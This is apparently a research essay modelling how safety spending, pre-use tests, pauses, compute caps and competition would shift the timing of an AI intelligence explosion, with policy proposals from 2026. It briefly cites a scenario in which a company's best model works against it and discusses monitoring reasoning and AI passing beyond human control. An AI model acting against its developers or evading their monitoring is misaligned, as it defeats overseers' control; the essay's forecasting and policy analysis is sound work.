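dA/dt is how fast A is rising, k sets the overall pace, and e sets how strongly progress feeds on itself. If e is zero, A grows by the same percentage every year. If e is above zero, the percentage keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

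Climbing from A to a slightly higher level, A + dA, takes a time of dA / (k × A^(1+e)). Adding up these times from today's level, A0, to infinity gives

time to runaway growth = 1 / (e × k × A0^e)

The total is finite because each doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion. Suppose e is 0.2, A0 is 1 and k is 1.1 per year, so A would triple in a year if it kept growing at its starting rate. The first doubling takes about seven months, and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before. All of them together take about four and a half years.

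The equation could describe a long stretch of growth before some limit takes over, so using it doesn't require believing that AI will become infinitely good. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this.

Ord also shows where the exponent comes from. He starts with a standard economic model of research and replaces human researchers with AI:

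dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^a × A^(1−β)

C is compute, so C × A is total AI labour, and δ is how productive that labour is. The exponent a is at most 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. This is the first equation again, with k = δ × C^a and e = a − β, so runaway growth requires a > β. In the example, a is 0.5 and β is 0.3.

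Researchers usually report the ratio r = a/β, which has to be above 1. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record how much each change improves its play. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts r for Stockfish at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Its median estimates for four other kinds of software are above 1, but each rests on a single average growth rate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. The example's r is about 1.7.

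Chan and colleagues calculate that with r in that range and no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. In the equation above, growth reaches ten times its starting rate when nine-tenths of the time to runaway growth has passed. If their calculation follows a similar curve, runaway growth would come about 20 months after full automation, much sooner than in the example.

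Epoch AI warns that the equation overstates the case for runaway growth from software if researchers also need a lot of compute for experiments and better software doesn't reduce that need. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, software alone can't produce runaway growth.

### A share of resources

Suppose a laboratory moves a share s of its compute from capability research to safety. C falls to (1 − s) × C, so k becomes

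k × (1 − s)^a

With s at 20% and a at 0.5, k falls by 11%. The time to runaway growth is inversely proportional to k, so it gets 12% longer. This adds about six months in the example and ten weeks on the 20-month schedule. If s is instead 6%, the share of research compute that Anthropic reported for safety, the delay in the example is only seven weeks.

Other safety measures fit into the same formula. Safety training that makes AI researchers 20% less productive reduces C × A by 20%, as does diverting 20% of the chips. Monitoring that adds 20% to the compute for each job lengthens the time until the date by almost 10%.

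The result depends on a. If a were 1, so that doubling the labour always doubled the research, a 20% share would delay the date by 25% instead of 12%. A higher a would also raise e unless β rose with it, so a forecaster who changes a also has to check β.

A safety tax of this kind can delay runaway growth but can't prevent it, because it lowers k without changing e. The delay is shorter if the tax starts late. A 20% share for safety, introduced a year before the runaway date, adds only six weeks.

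### A tax that changes during takeoff

A fixed s is convenient but probably wrong. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats the tax as varying with a technology's capability. Some safety problems need little further work once someone finds a solution, as with error-correcting codes for noisy signals. Others need continuing work, as with computer security, where each change to the underlying systems gives attackers new openings. Many need a large initial effort and then a small amount of permanent work.

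Cotton-Barratt defines the tax as spending on safety divided by spending on capability, so a tax of 10% means an s of 9%, and a tax of 100% means an s of 50%. He expects the tax to start low, because weak technology does little harm, peak while people are still learning how to make powerful versions safe, and then settle at the cost of applying what they have learned. He thinks the peak for AI will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

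In the example, a peak that comes late adds less time than an early one of the same height:

| Stage of takeoff | Time without a tax | Added if s is 50% | Added if s is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rises from 1 to 10 | 20 months | 8 months | 44 months |
| A rises from 10 to 100 | 13 months | 5 months | 27 months |
| A rises from 100 to 1,000 | 8 months | 3 months | 17 months |

The later stages are short, so slowing them by the same percentage adds fewer months. But a laboratory that spends 90% of its compute on safety at that point gives up far more progress per month, and a competitor that doesn't could pull far ahead. Cotton-Barratt guesses that whether developers can coordinate to accept the tax depends most on how high it peaks, and next on how suddenly the peak arrives.

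A sudden peak in the safety tax can force a pause in capability research. Suppose a laboratory has spent 100 units on capability and 10 on safety, and then a jump in capability raises the required ratio of safety to capability spending from 10% to 20%. The laboratory is now 10 units short on safety. If it spends 40 units a year in total, it has to put everything into safety for three months before capability research can continue.

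The performance lost to safety training could fall as models get larger. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) derives a loss with two parts. One depends on the structure of the data and never disappears, while the other shrinks as the model's dimension (roughly, the width of its internal representations) grows. If these were 2% and 8% of performance, doubling the dimension would halve the second part and cut the total from 10% to 6%. The loss would therefore fall during a takeoff driven by bigger models, but not during one where companies only improve the software and keep models the same size.

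### A wait after each generation

The equation treats progress as continuous, although laboratories improve AI one model at a time. Ord calls the time for one pass through the research loop the *generation time*. He describes an early example by Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the AI researchers would then run twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on, completing infinitely many doublings within four years.

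Suppose generations of AI models follow the same pattern, taking 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on. Each must also pass a one-month safety test. The table gives the time until the last generation is finished and, where there are tests, has passed:

| | Six generations | Ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 11.8 months | 12.0 months |
| Work on the next generation waits for each test | 17.8 months | 22.0 months |
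| Work waits, but each test is 25% shorter than the last | 15.1 months | 15.8 months |
| Work continues during tests, with one test at a time | 14.5 months | 18.5 months |
| Work continues, with any number of tests at once | 12.8 months | 13.0 months |

In the second row, testing takes one of the first seven months, but by the sixth generation the laboratory develops a model in less than six days and then tests it for a month before using it.

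A fixed wait also rules out runaway growth in a finite time. Ord proves that such growth requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough for their sum to be finite, so any minimum generation time prevents it, however much each generation improves. A fixed-length test that every model had to pass before the next one could start would set such a minimum. Progress could still be very fast. If each generation doubled A, one generation a month would multiply A by about 4,000 in a year.

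Testing no longer rules out runaway growth if the tests also get shorter by a constant percentage with each generation. In the third row, the tests take at most four months in total, no matter how many generations there are. Much therefore depends on whether AI can speed up testing as it speeds up research. AI could write and run tests faster, but some tests may depend on people reading results or on watching a model for weeks.

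Continuing work during a test avoids most of the delay, but it means using a model that hasn't passed to build the next one. If the model fails, the laboratory has to throw away or recheck the work it did in the meantime. It may also have let a dangerous model help design its successor, which testing before internal use is meant to prevent.

The test's effect also depends on which other steps take a fixed amount of time. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, and that there is no direct evidence of how much such steps would limit progress. If no generation could take less than three months, six generations would take 21 months without tests and 27 with them. The tests would then add 29% to the total time, compared with 51% in the first two rows of the table.

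Laboratories may avoid long training runs by continuing to improve the same model after its initial training, or by training new models more efficiently. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that better algorithms have already made training runs and experiments more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. Ord expects training time to reach some lower limit eventually. As laboratories shorten the other steps, a safety test of fixed length slows them down proportionally more.

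A continuous model can include the same effect by making today's progress depend on older software:

dA/dt at time t = k × A(t − T)^(1+e)

T is the time between improving the software and using the improvement in research, so a one-month safety test adds a month to T. As long as T can't fall to zero, growth can be faster than exponential but can't become infinite in a finite time.

Ord mentions another possible restriction, a limit on how much capability may increase each month. In the first equation, this is a ceiling on the growth rate of A. If the ceiling were twice the starting rate, it would take effect halfway to the runaway date. After that, A would grow about ninefold a year in the example and never run away.

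### Pauses and catch-up

Modeling a triggered pause requires three numbers: p, the expected number of pauses per year of research; d, how long each pause lasts; and c, the share of the lost time the laboratory later makes up.

average delay per year of research = p × d × (1 − c)

If the laboratory pauses for two months every two years and makes up none of the lost time, it loses an average of one month a year, which adds four and a half months to the example. If it makes up half of the lost time, the delay is a little over two months.

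Incidents may depend on how many new models a laboratory trains, whereas a yearly chance assumes that they depend on how much time passes. If each generation of models has a 20% chance of a two-month pause, ten generations lose four months on average, even if they would otherwise take only a year. A 50% yearly chance of the same pause would predict an average loss of only one month for that year of research. A forecaster who estimates p from a period of slow progress could therefore expect too few pauses in a fast takeoff.

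Catch-up happens because of overhang. Chips can keep arriving during a pause, so k is higher when research resumes. If compute grows by 2.2x a year, the rate for OpenAI in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, runaway growth in the example comes after about two years and seven months instead of four and a half years. A one-year pause then has the following effect:

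| Start of a one-year pause | Delay to runaway growth |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 5 months |
| After one year | 7 months |
| After two years | 10 months |

When work restarts, the laboratory has 2.2 times as much compute, which makes k about 1.5 times as high. An early pause leaves more time to benefit from the extra compute. If the pause also stopped deliveries of new chips, the delay would be a full year in every row. The calculation also assumes that investors keep paying for chips that capability researchers aren't allowed to use.

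*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* goes further and argues that a pause could make the takeoff itself faster. Its model adds up three sources of capability, each on a logarithmic scale: spending on training, chip efficiency and software efficiency. Takeoff starts when the total reaches a fixed level. If developers have made less software progress by then, they must have reached that level with more money or better chips, and they still have many easy software improvements left to find.

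More compute also lets laboratories find software improvements faster. After training a model, a laboratory can use the same chips to run many copies of it as researchers. The post assumes that 100 times as much spending allows ten times as many copies, and that research output grows with the square root of the number of copies. The post therefore multiplies the speed of software research by a little over three.

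The post simulates a world in which spending on training grows three times as fast before takeoff. The maximum speed of takeoff rises from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, or from 24 to 52 when the simulation includes the extra copies. The post predicts a similar effect from a pause that mainly holds back software, but doesn't simulate one.

The post's numbers are too arbitrary to show how large the effect would be. The post calls them more illustrative than predictive, and warns that it could greatly overestimate the effect of running more copies. A reader objected that it treats the spending overhang as fixed, though the overhang grows as the world buys more AI chips. Raising spending early would then help more than the post suggests, because it uses up an overhang that would otherwise keep growing.

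The direction of the effect is plausible, though, and also follows from the first equation. If software research pauses while chips accumulate, A is lower and k is higher when work resumes, so takeoff starts later but goes faster. Whether that is worse depends on what people do with the extra time, which neither model includes. The post also finds no effect if spending would have reached its maximum before takeoff anyway.

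A threshold can redirect work instead of stopping it. IFP proposes that when automated AI research crosses a threshold for severe risk, incentives should move resources from the risky activities to uses such as serving existing models and building applications. In the equation, this is a jump in s once A passes some level. The chips would still earn money, but a laboratory could move them back into research later, so an overhang would remain.

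### Reliability as an input

So far, safety work has only taken something away from research. It can add something if AI researchers need to be reliable as well as skilled. Suppose their usefulness, Q, depends on their skill, A, and their reliability, R:

Q = (w × A^ρ + (1 − w) × R^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Economists call this a constant-elasticity formula. The weight w sets how much skill matters, and ρ sets how well one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If ρ is below zero, the two inputs are complements. In the AI Futures Project's August forecast, Brendan Halstead suspected that skill and alignment might be complements.

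Total AI labour is now C × Q instead of C × A. Take w = 0.5 and ρ = −1, and suppose a laboratory spends 20% of its compute on safety work that doubles reliability:

| Laboratory | Skill | Reliability | Q | Compute left for research | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled but unreliable AI, before | 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 100% | 1x |
| The same AI, after safety work | 4 | 2 | 2.7 | 80% | 1.15x |
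| Reliable but unskilled AI, before | 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 100% | 1x |
| The same AI, after safety work | 1 | 8 | 1.8 | 80% | 0.94x |

The same safety budget speeds up one laboratory by 15% and slows the other by 6%. The first has unreliable AI and would break even if reliability rose by just a third. The second could not come out ahead even with perfectly reliable AI, because its researchers lack skill.

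Reliability can also determine whether runaway growth happens at all. If it stays at 1, Q can't rise above 2 however skilled the AI becomes. In place of e = a − β, the strength of the feedback is

e = a × η − β

where η is the percentage by which Q rises when skill rises by 1%. For the unreliable AI in the first row, η is 0.2. With a at 0.5 and β at 0.3, e is −0.2, so progress slows down over time. If safety work makes reliability grow as fast as skill, Q grows just as fast as both of them and e returns to 0.2. A proportional tax could never make that difference.

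Cunningham and colleagues describe how the link between capability and research weakens in a similar way when another input, such as human labour, data or compute for experiments, is scarce. They also point out that a laboratory can pass the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration and later fall below it. Changes in reliability could move a laboratory across that threshold more than once if skill and safety work advance at different times.

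*Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* compares AI to cars, which it says were so dangerous at first that making them safer was a large part of making them useful. Later safety features made driving less pleasant, and manufacturers now leave out some that would reduce performance too much. In the formula, cars moved from the first laboratory's position to the second's. AI might not follow the same path, because each gain in skill can create new ways to fail and make reliability scarce again.

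### How much safety would competitors choose?

A forecaster also has to decide what determines s. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models it as a choice made by teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions, q, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. Its AI works safely with probability q and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' hostility, h, ranges from 0, where they don't mind who succeeds, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

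Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth q × h. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and the cut adds x to the chance of disaster in those cases. The gain and the loss balance when

q = μ / (h × n)

If this comes to more than 1, teams choose complete safety. They take fewer precautions when there are more competitors, when they are more hostile, and when cutting corners helps more compared with being capable. With μ set to 1, the chances of disaster are:

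| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any team's capability | Teams know only their own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, h = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, h = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, h = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, h = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's progress. A team that knows it is behind has more reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. This counts against proposals to publish more about laboratories' progress, although the model leaves out what governments and the public could do with the information.

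These choices can set the size of the proportional tax, s. Suppose complete safety takes 20% of resources and partial precautions take proportionally less. Two fully hostile teams that know nothing about their capabilities choose a q of 0.5, so s is 10% and runaway growth comes 5% later. With five teams, s is 4% and runaway growth comes 2% later. In this model, competition speeds up takeoff mostly because teams put less into safety.

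The size of a competitor's lead could matter too. In the model of rival states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology before catching up if the states are only moderately hostile or it isn't very capable. A forecaster could therefore let s depend on the gap between the leading laboratories as well as their number.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that precautions always slow a team down. That assumption fits safety work that diverts compute or makes the team wait for tests, but it doesn't fit a laboratory held back by unreliable AI. Such a laboratory would do some safety work even in a race, because otherwise it would fall behind. It would stop when further safety work would slow it down overall, which could be well before it had done enough to make its AI safe.

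### Which numbers have data?

| Quantity | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| r, which determines whether e is above zero | 0.83 for Stockfish; 1.2 to 1.9 for parts of AI research | Estimates fall on both sides of 1 |
| a, the effect of extra labour | The AI Futures Model uses 0.5 for coding labour | A modelling choice, and coding is only part of research |
| s, safety's share of resources | 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week | Anthropic decided what counted as safety |
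| Generation time | Training runs can take three months or more | Unknown how far AI could shorten them |
| Length of safety tests | Some dates of internal use and release | The gaps include other work |
| p and d, the number and length of pauses | OpenAI's two halts in 2026 lasted 25 days in total | One company and one year |
| c, the share of lost time made up | Growth in compute gives a rough guide | Depends on whether chips keep arriving |
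| w, ρ and R, the role of reliability | Agents' success rates and the time people spend checking | No common scale for skill and reliability |

Laboratories could easily fill some of these gaps. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, data and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Chan and colleagues propose standard reports to governments and outside auditors on similar questions. Such figures would narrow the range for k, a and e. For reliability, laboratories could also record how much agent work they reject and how long people spend checking it, then test how research output changes when a safety method reduces either.

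For now, uncertainty about the feedback loop matters more than uncertainty about a moderate tax. If a is 0.5 and the starting pace is the same as in the example, runaway growth is about 11 years away when r is 1.2 and less than four years away when r is 1.9. Diverting a fifth of compute to safety would delay it by about 15 months in the first case and about five and a half months in the second. If r is 0.83, as it seems to be for Stockfish, software alone never produces runaway growth, with or without the tax.

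## How far would a deliberate slowdown move the forecast dates?

Published estimates of the delay range from a few months to ten years because they describe very different forms of deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project assumes no large-scale slowdown in its forecasts. To drop that assumption, a forecaster needs to know how long a slowdown would delay a milestone and how likely the slowdown is.

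### Scenarios of a slowdown

In one ending of *AI 2027*, the leading company finds signs that its best model is working against it. The company returns to an older model, builds successors whose reasoning people can read, and still reaches superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything) in the spring of 2028. That is only a few months later than in the ending where the company races ahead.

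The delay is much longer in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Progress that would have taken four years from 2026 takes 14, which is less than a third of the unrestricted speed. The project has since moved its forecasts earlier, so the agreement might now have to slow progress even more to delay superintelligence until 2040.

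In the scenario, most of the remaining progress comes from adding compute, while the governments try to suppress better algorithms. Readers of the announcement disagreed about whether suppression would work. One expected researchers to find and publish an algorithm that could run a superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted penalties for spreading such ideas. Another replied that around 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, which governments can control more easily. If the first reader is right, the agreement could fail long before 2040.

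### A cap on research compute

The best-specified proposal, in Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), would limit the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research. Capability research includes training more capable models, running experiments, preparing data, and running the AI agents that help with any of these. It also includes work that improves both safety and capability. Larsen and Dean "roughly estimate" that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

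In their example, a company without a cap uses 64% of its compute for capability research and another 2% to serve customers whose conversations it later trains on. A 15% cap would leave it with less than a quarter of that research compute. It could use the rest of its compute to serve customers or do safety research.

The equation for runaway growth in the previous section gives a rough check on their estimate. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute (an *a* of 0.5), cutting research compute from 66% to 15% of the total reduces the pace to 48% of what it was, so the remaining research takes 2.1 times as long. But if the company's total compute triples every year, it will have its old amount of research compute back after 16 months, even with the cap, so the delay can't be longer than that.

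| Date of runaway growth without a cap | Delay if total compute stays the same | Delay if total compute triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 13 months | 8 months |
| End of 2028 | 26 months | 12 months |
| End of 2029 | 40 months | 14 months |

Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year is plausible on these assumptions. Changing the assumptions one at a time, starting from the case where compute triples and runaway growth is due at the end of 2028, shows what the result depends on:

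| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Research depends less on compute (*a* is 0.3) | 9 months |
| Research depends more on compute (*a* is 0.65) | 13 months |
| The cap is 20% | 9 months |
| The cap is 5% | 22 months |
| The cap starts a year later | 8 months |
| The cap ends after one year | 3 months |

The last row matters most for policy. A company that has kept buying chips gets more than four times as much research compute on the day the cap ends, and soon makes up most of the lost time. Larsen and Dean don't expect the cap to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A.

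In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested tighter limits, under which companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. The project assumed that the safety research would also advance capabilities about as much as spending another 5% of compute on them would. By the calculation above, this side effect would shorten the delay from 22 months to 16.

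The project also acknowledges that a fixed cap gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The project would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and better AI could help with safety research.

### Waiting before using a new model

Another way to slow AI self-improvement is to stop companies from using their newest models for research. The AI Futures Project suggested allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the newest models would have at least 5.6 times as much of it as the allowed ones. This rule would slow progress less than a compute cap at first and more later. The rule would have little effect if AI turned out not to speed up research much, so people who doubt that a fast takeoff is possible have less reason to oppose it.

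On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a much shorter wait, saying that Anthropic would not use a new frontier model for capability research in the first 14 days after training it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is scathing about the 14-day wait. He supposes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, less than three months. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

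Häggström meant this as a generous estimate, because he assumed that research would stop completely during each wait. In practice, researchers would carry on with the previous model. If each new model made research 50% faster, a 14-day wait would set them back less than five days, or four weeks over six generations. Waits of 90 days would set them back six months in total. The delay would be longer if each new model brought a bigger speedup, as it might in a takeoff.

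Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to The Straits Times, the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

### A limit based on perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to agree on a limit for the models themselves. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which he published in November 2026, proposes to base it partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Companies usually report its logarithm:

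log-perplexity = −(average of log p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. A lower figure means better predictions. OpenAI measures this on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
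| The model that began solving major open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

The last column assumes natural logarithms, which are standard for this measure.

Pachocki proposes that no company should pass an agreed level until researchers reach a specific safety milestone, such as a replacement for today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He doesn't name the level. The delay would last from when companies reached that level until researchers reached the milestone. If companies were ready to pass the level in June 2027 and the new monitoring method arrived in December, they would wait six months. If the method arrived first, they wouldn't have to wait.

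Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity limit would cover better algorithms as well as bigger computers. One METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, preferred it for this reason. But it misses progress made after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A limit at that level would have allowed nearly all the progress in reasoning models.

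Pachocki acknowledges this problem, and also that companies' scores are hard to compare because each company uses different data. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that no such figures were available from other laboratories. Those laboratories would have to publish some before anyone could set a common limit.

### What companies have promised

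Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in the summer of 2026, before their bosses called for pacing. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He didn't want to halt training. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk also backed Amodei (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm,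 urges slowdown in AI development*).

Amodei's November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

In early December, the limits on development were still proposals or voluntary promises. Anthropic calls its 14-day wait an experiment. Neither California's SB 53 nor the voluntary White House accord requires companies to slow down. Trump has rejected a slowdown, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissed Amodei's first essay as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

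Voluntary promises are weakest when a company fears losing customers to a competitor. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) cites a clause that OpenAI added to its safety framework in 2025, which lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

Mowshowitz thinks the companies have also fallen short on evaluators. They have given outsiders some access, but not the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets. He supports mandatory risk reports and audits but doubts they will have much effect unless somebody can act on a bad result.

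### Could companies get around a cap?

A company under a compute cap would have strong reasons to describe capability research as something else. It could also pay another firm to generate training data for it. In the fuller online version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen consider these two loopholes especially worrying because companies could use them without intending to lie. For example, an engineer might sincerely classify a project as safety research even though it also improves the next model.

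They would use audited compute reports, like those Lifland proposed, to check compliance. Companies would produce the reports perhaps every two weeks by logging every job on their chips and classifying the jobs with a mixture of AI and human review. The companies would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that they had classified as something other than capability research.

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic system could verify a slowdown when companies have so much to gain from cheating. They argue that with further measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that meant a company with a 15% cap could really use 21% of its compute for capability research, the 12-month delay would fall to nine months.

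The AI Futures Project instead proposes making companies publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then be paying for research that its competitors got free. But companies might keep their most advanced methods out of safety research to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful.

International agreements are harder to check. Commenters on Plan A worried that if both governments learned an efficient recipe for superintelligence, each could run it in secret. They also noted that Plan A expects the agreement to break down eventually. On that view, the agreement's main value is to let alignment research get ahead before the race resumes.

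### Would rivals catch up?

A slowdown by one company may barely affect the date when somebody first builds a superhuman AI researcher. Suppose Anthropic leads OpenAI by three months and delays its own work by a year. OpenAI then gets there first, only three months later than Anthropic would have. The date moves by a full year only if every company within a year of the lead slows down too.

If all American companies slowed down, the remaining competition would come mainly from China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of Forethought estimates that the US has nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because extra compute has diminishing returns, the American laboratory's research is about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Parrack thinks American laboratories could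 therefore slow down a good deal and still keep pace.

A 15% cap would use up slightly more than this advantage. The American laboratory would keep 23% of its former research compute, which is about 80% as much as its Chinese counterpart would have, and would work at 89% of the Chinese laboratory's speed. Its lead would shrink by about six weeks a year. A lead of several months could last a few years at that rate, but not the 14 years of Plan A. China could also close the gap faster by pooling the compute of several laboratories, an objection that Parrack considers.

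ChinaTalk similarly concludes that restricting American research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. It puts Chinese models six to seven months behind public American ones, and guesses that companies' unreleased models add about two months to the gap. It also argues that Chinese laboratories benefit from being behind in ways other than distillation. For example, they can buy training tasks and datasets for much less money months after American companies did. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy.

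Based on IFP's estimates, a 15% cap might roughly halve the American lead over China. If the cap cut the American advantage in research compute from 16-fold to 3.6-fold, that advantage would be worth about six months instead of 13. If distillation still erased half of that lead, it would fall from six and a half months to three. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that a slowdown of this size would leave little room for another unless China joined in.

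Amodei therefore makes keeping ahead of China a condition of any slowdown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against theft and distillation. These measures would help prolong the lead, but they could make it harder to persuade China to join an agreement.

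Parrack adds that a steadier pace might not slow American companies much, since OpenAI lost weeks or months to halts and a cancelled release in 2026. This argument is more convincing for a modest slowdown than for a 15% cap, because OpenAI's two training halts together delayed it by less than a month if its progress stopped only while they lasted.

### Adding a slowdown to a forecast

A forecaster can combine the case with a slowdown and the case without one by weighting each by its probability:

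overall chance = (1 − q) × chance without a slowdown + q × chance with one

Here q is the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 without a slowdown and a 15% chance with one, and that q is 30%. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 15%, or 46.5%. These numbers are purely illustrative, as are those in the table, which assumes that the slowdown delays everything by exactly one year:

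| Milestone arrives by the end of | Without a slowdown | With a one-year delay | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 0% | 10.5% |
| 2028 | 60% | 15% | 46.5% |
| 2029 | 80% | 60% | 74% |

A deliberate slowdown would move the median forecast from about October 2028 to February 2029. This shift of roughly four months is close to the average delay of 0.3 years.

The possibility of a long slowdown moves the median forecast date less than the mean. If the delay were ten years, like the one in Plan A, the average delay would be three years, but the median would move by only nine or ten months, because most of the probability is still on no slowdown. A forecaster who publishes only a median would therefore leave out most of the effect.

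The formula also needs care when the chance of a slowdown depends on how fast AI is improving. Fast progress could frighten governments into acting. Suppose the chance of a slowdown is 40% if the milestone would otherwise arrive by the end of 2028, and 15% if it wouldn't. The average chance of a slowdown is still 30%, but the overall chance of reaching the milestone by that date falls from 46.5% to 42%. Fast progress could also leave governments too little time to act. If those chances of a slowdown were instead 20% and 45%, the overall chance of reaching the milestone by that date would rise from 46.5% to 51%.

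The probability of a slowdown is the hardest number to estimate. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give dates only for the case without a substantial slowdown. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and the leading companies say they agree, but the president has refused a slowdown, and the only waiting period a company has adopted lasts two weeks.

Any such probability also depends on the size of the slowdown. Some slowdown is nearly certain, since Anthropic has already postponed a training run. A 15% cap on every American company is much less likely, and an agreement with China that lasts until 2040 is less likely still. A forecaster could give each slowdown its own probability and delay, then add them up in the same way.
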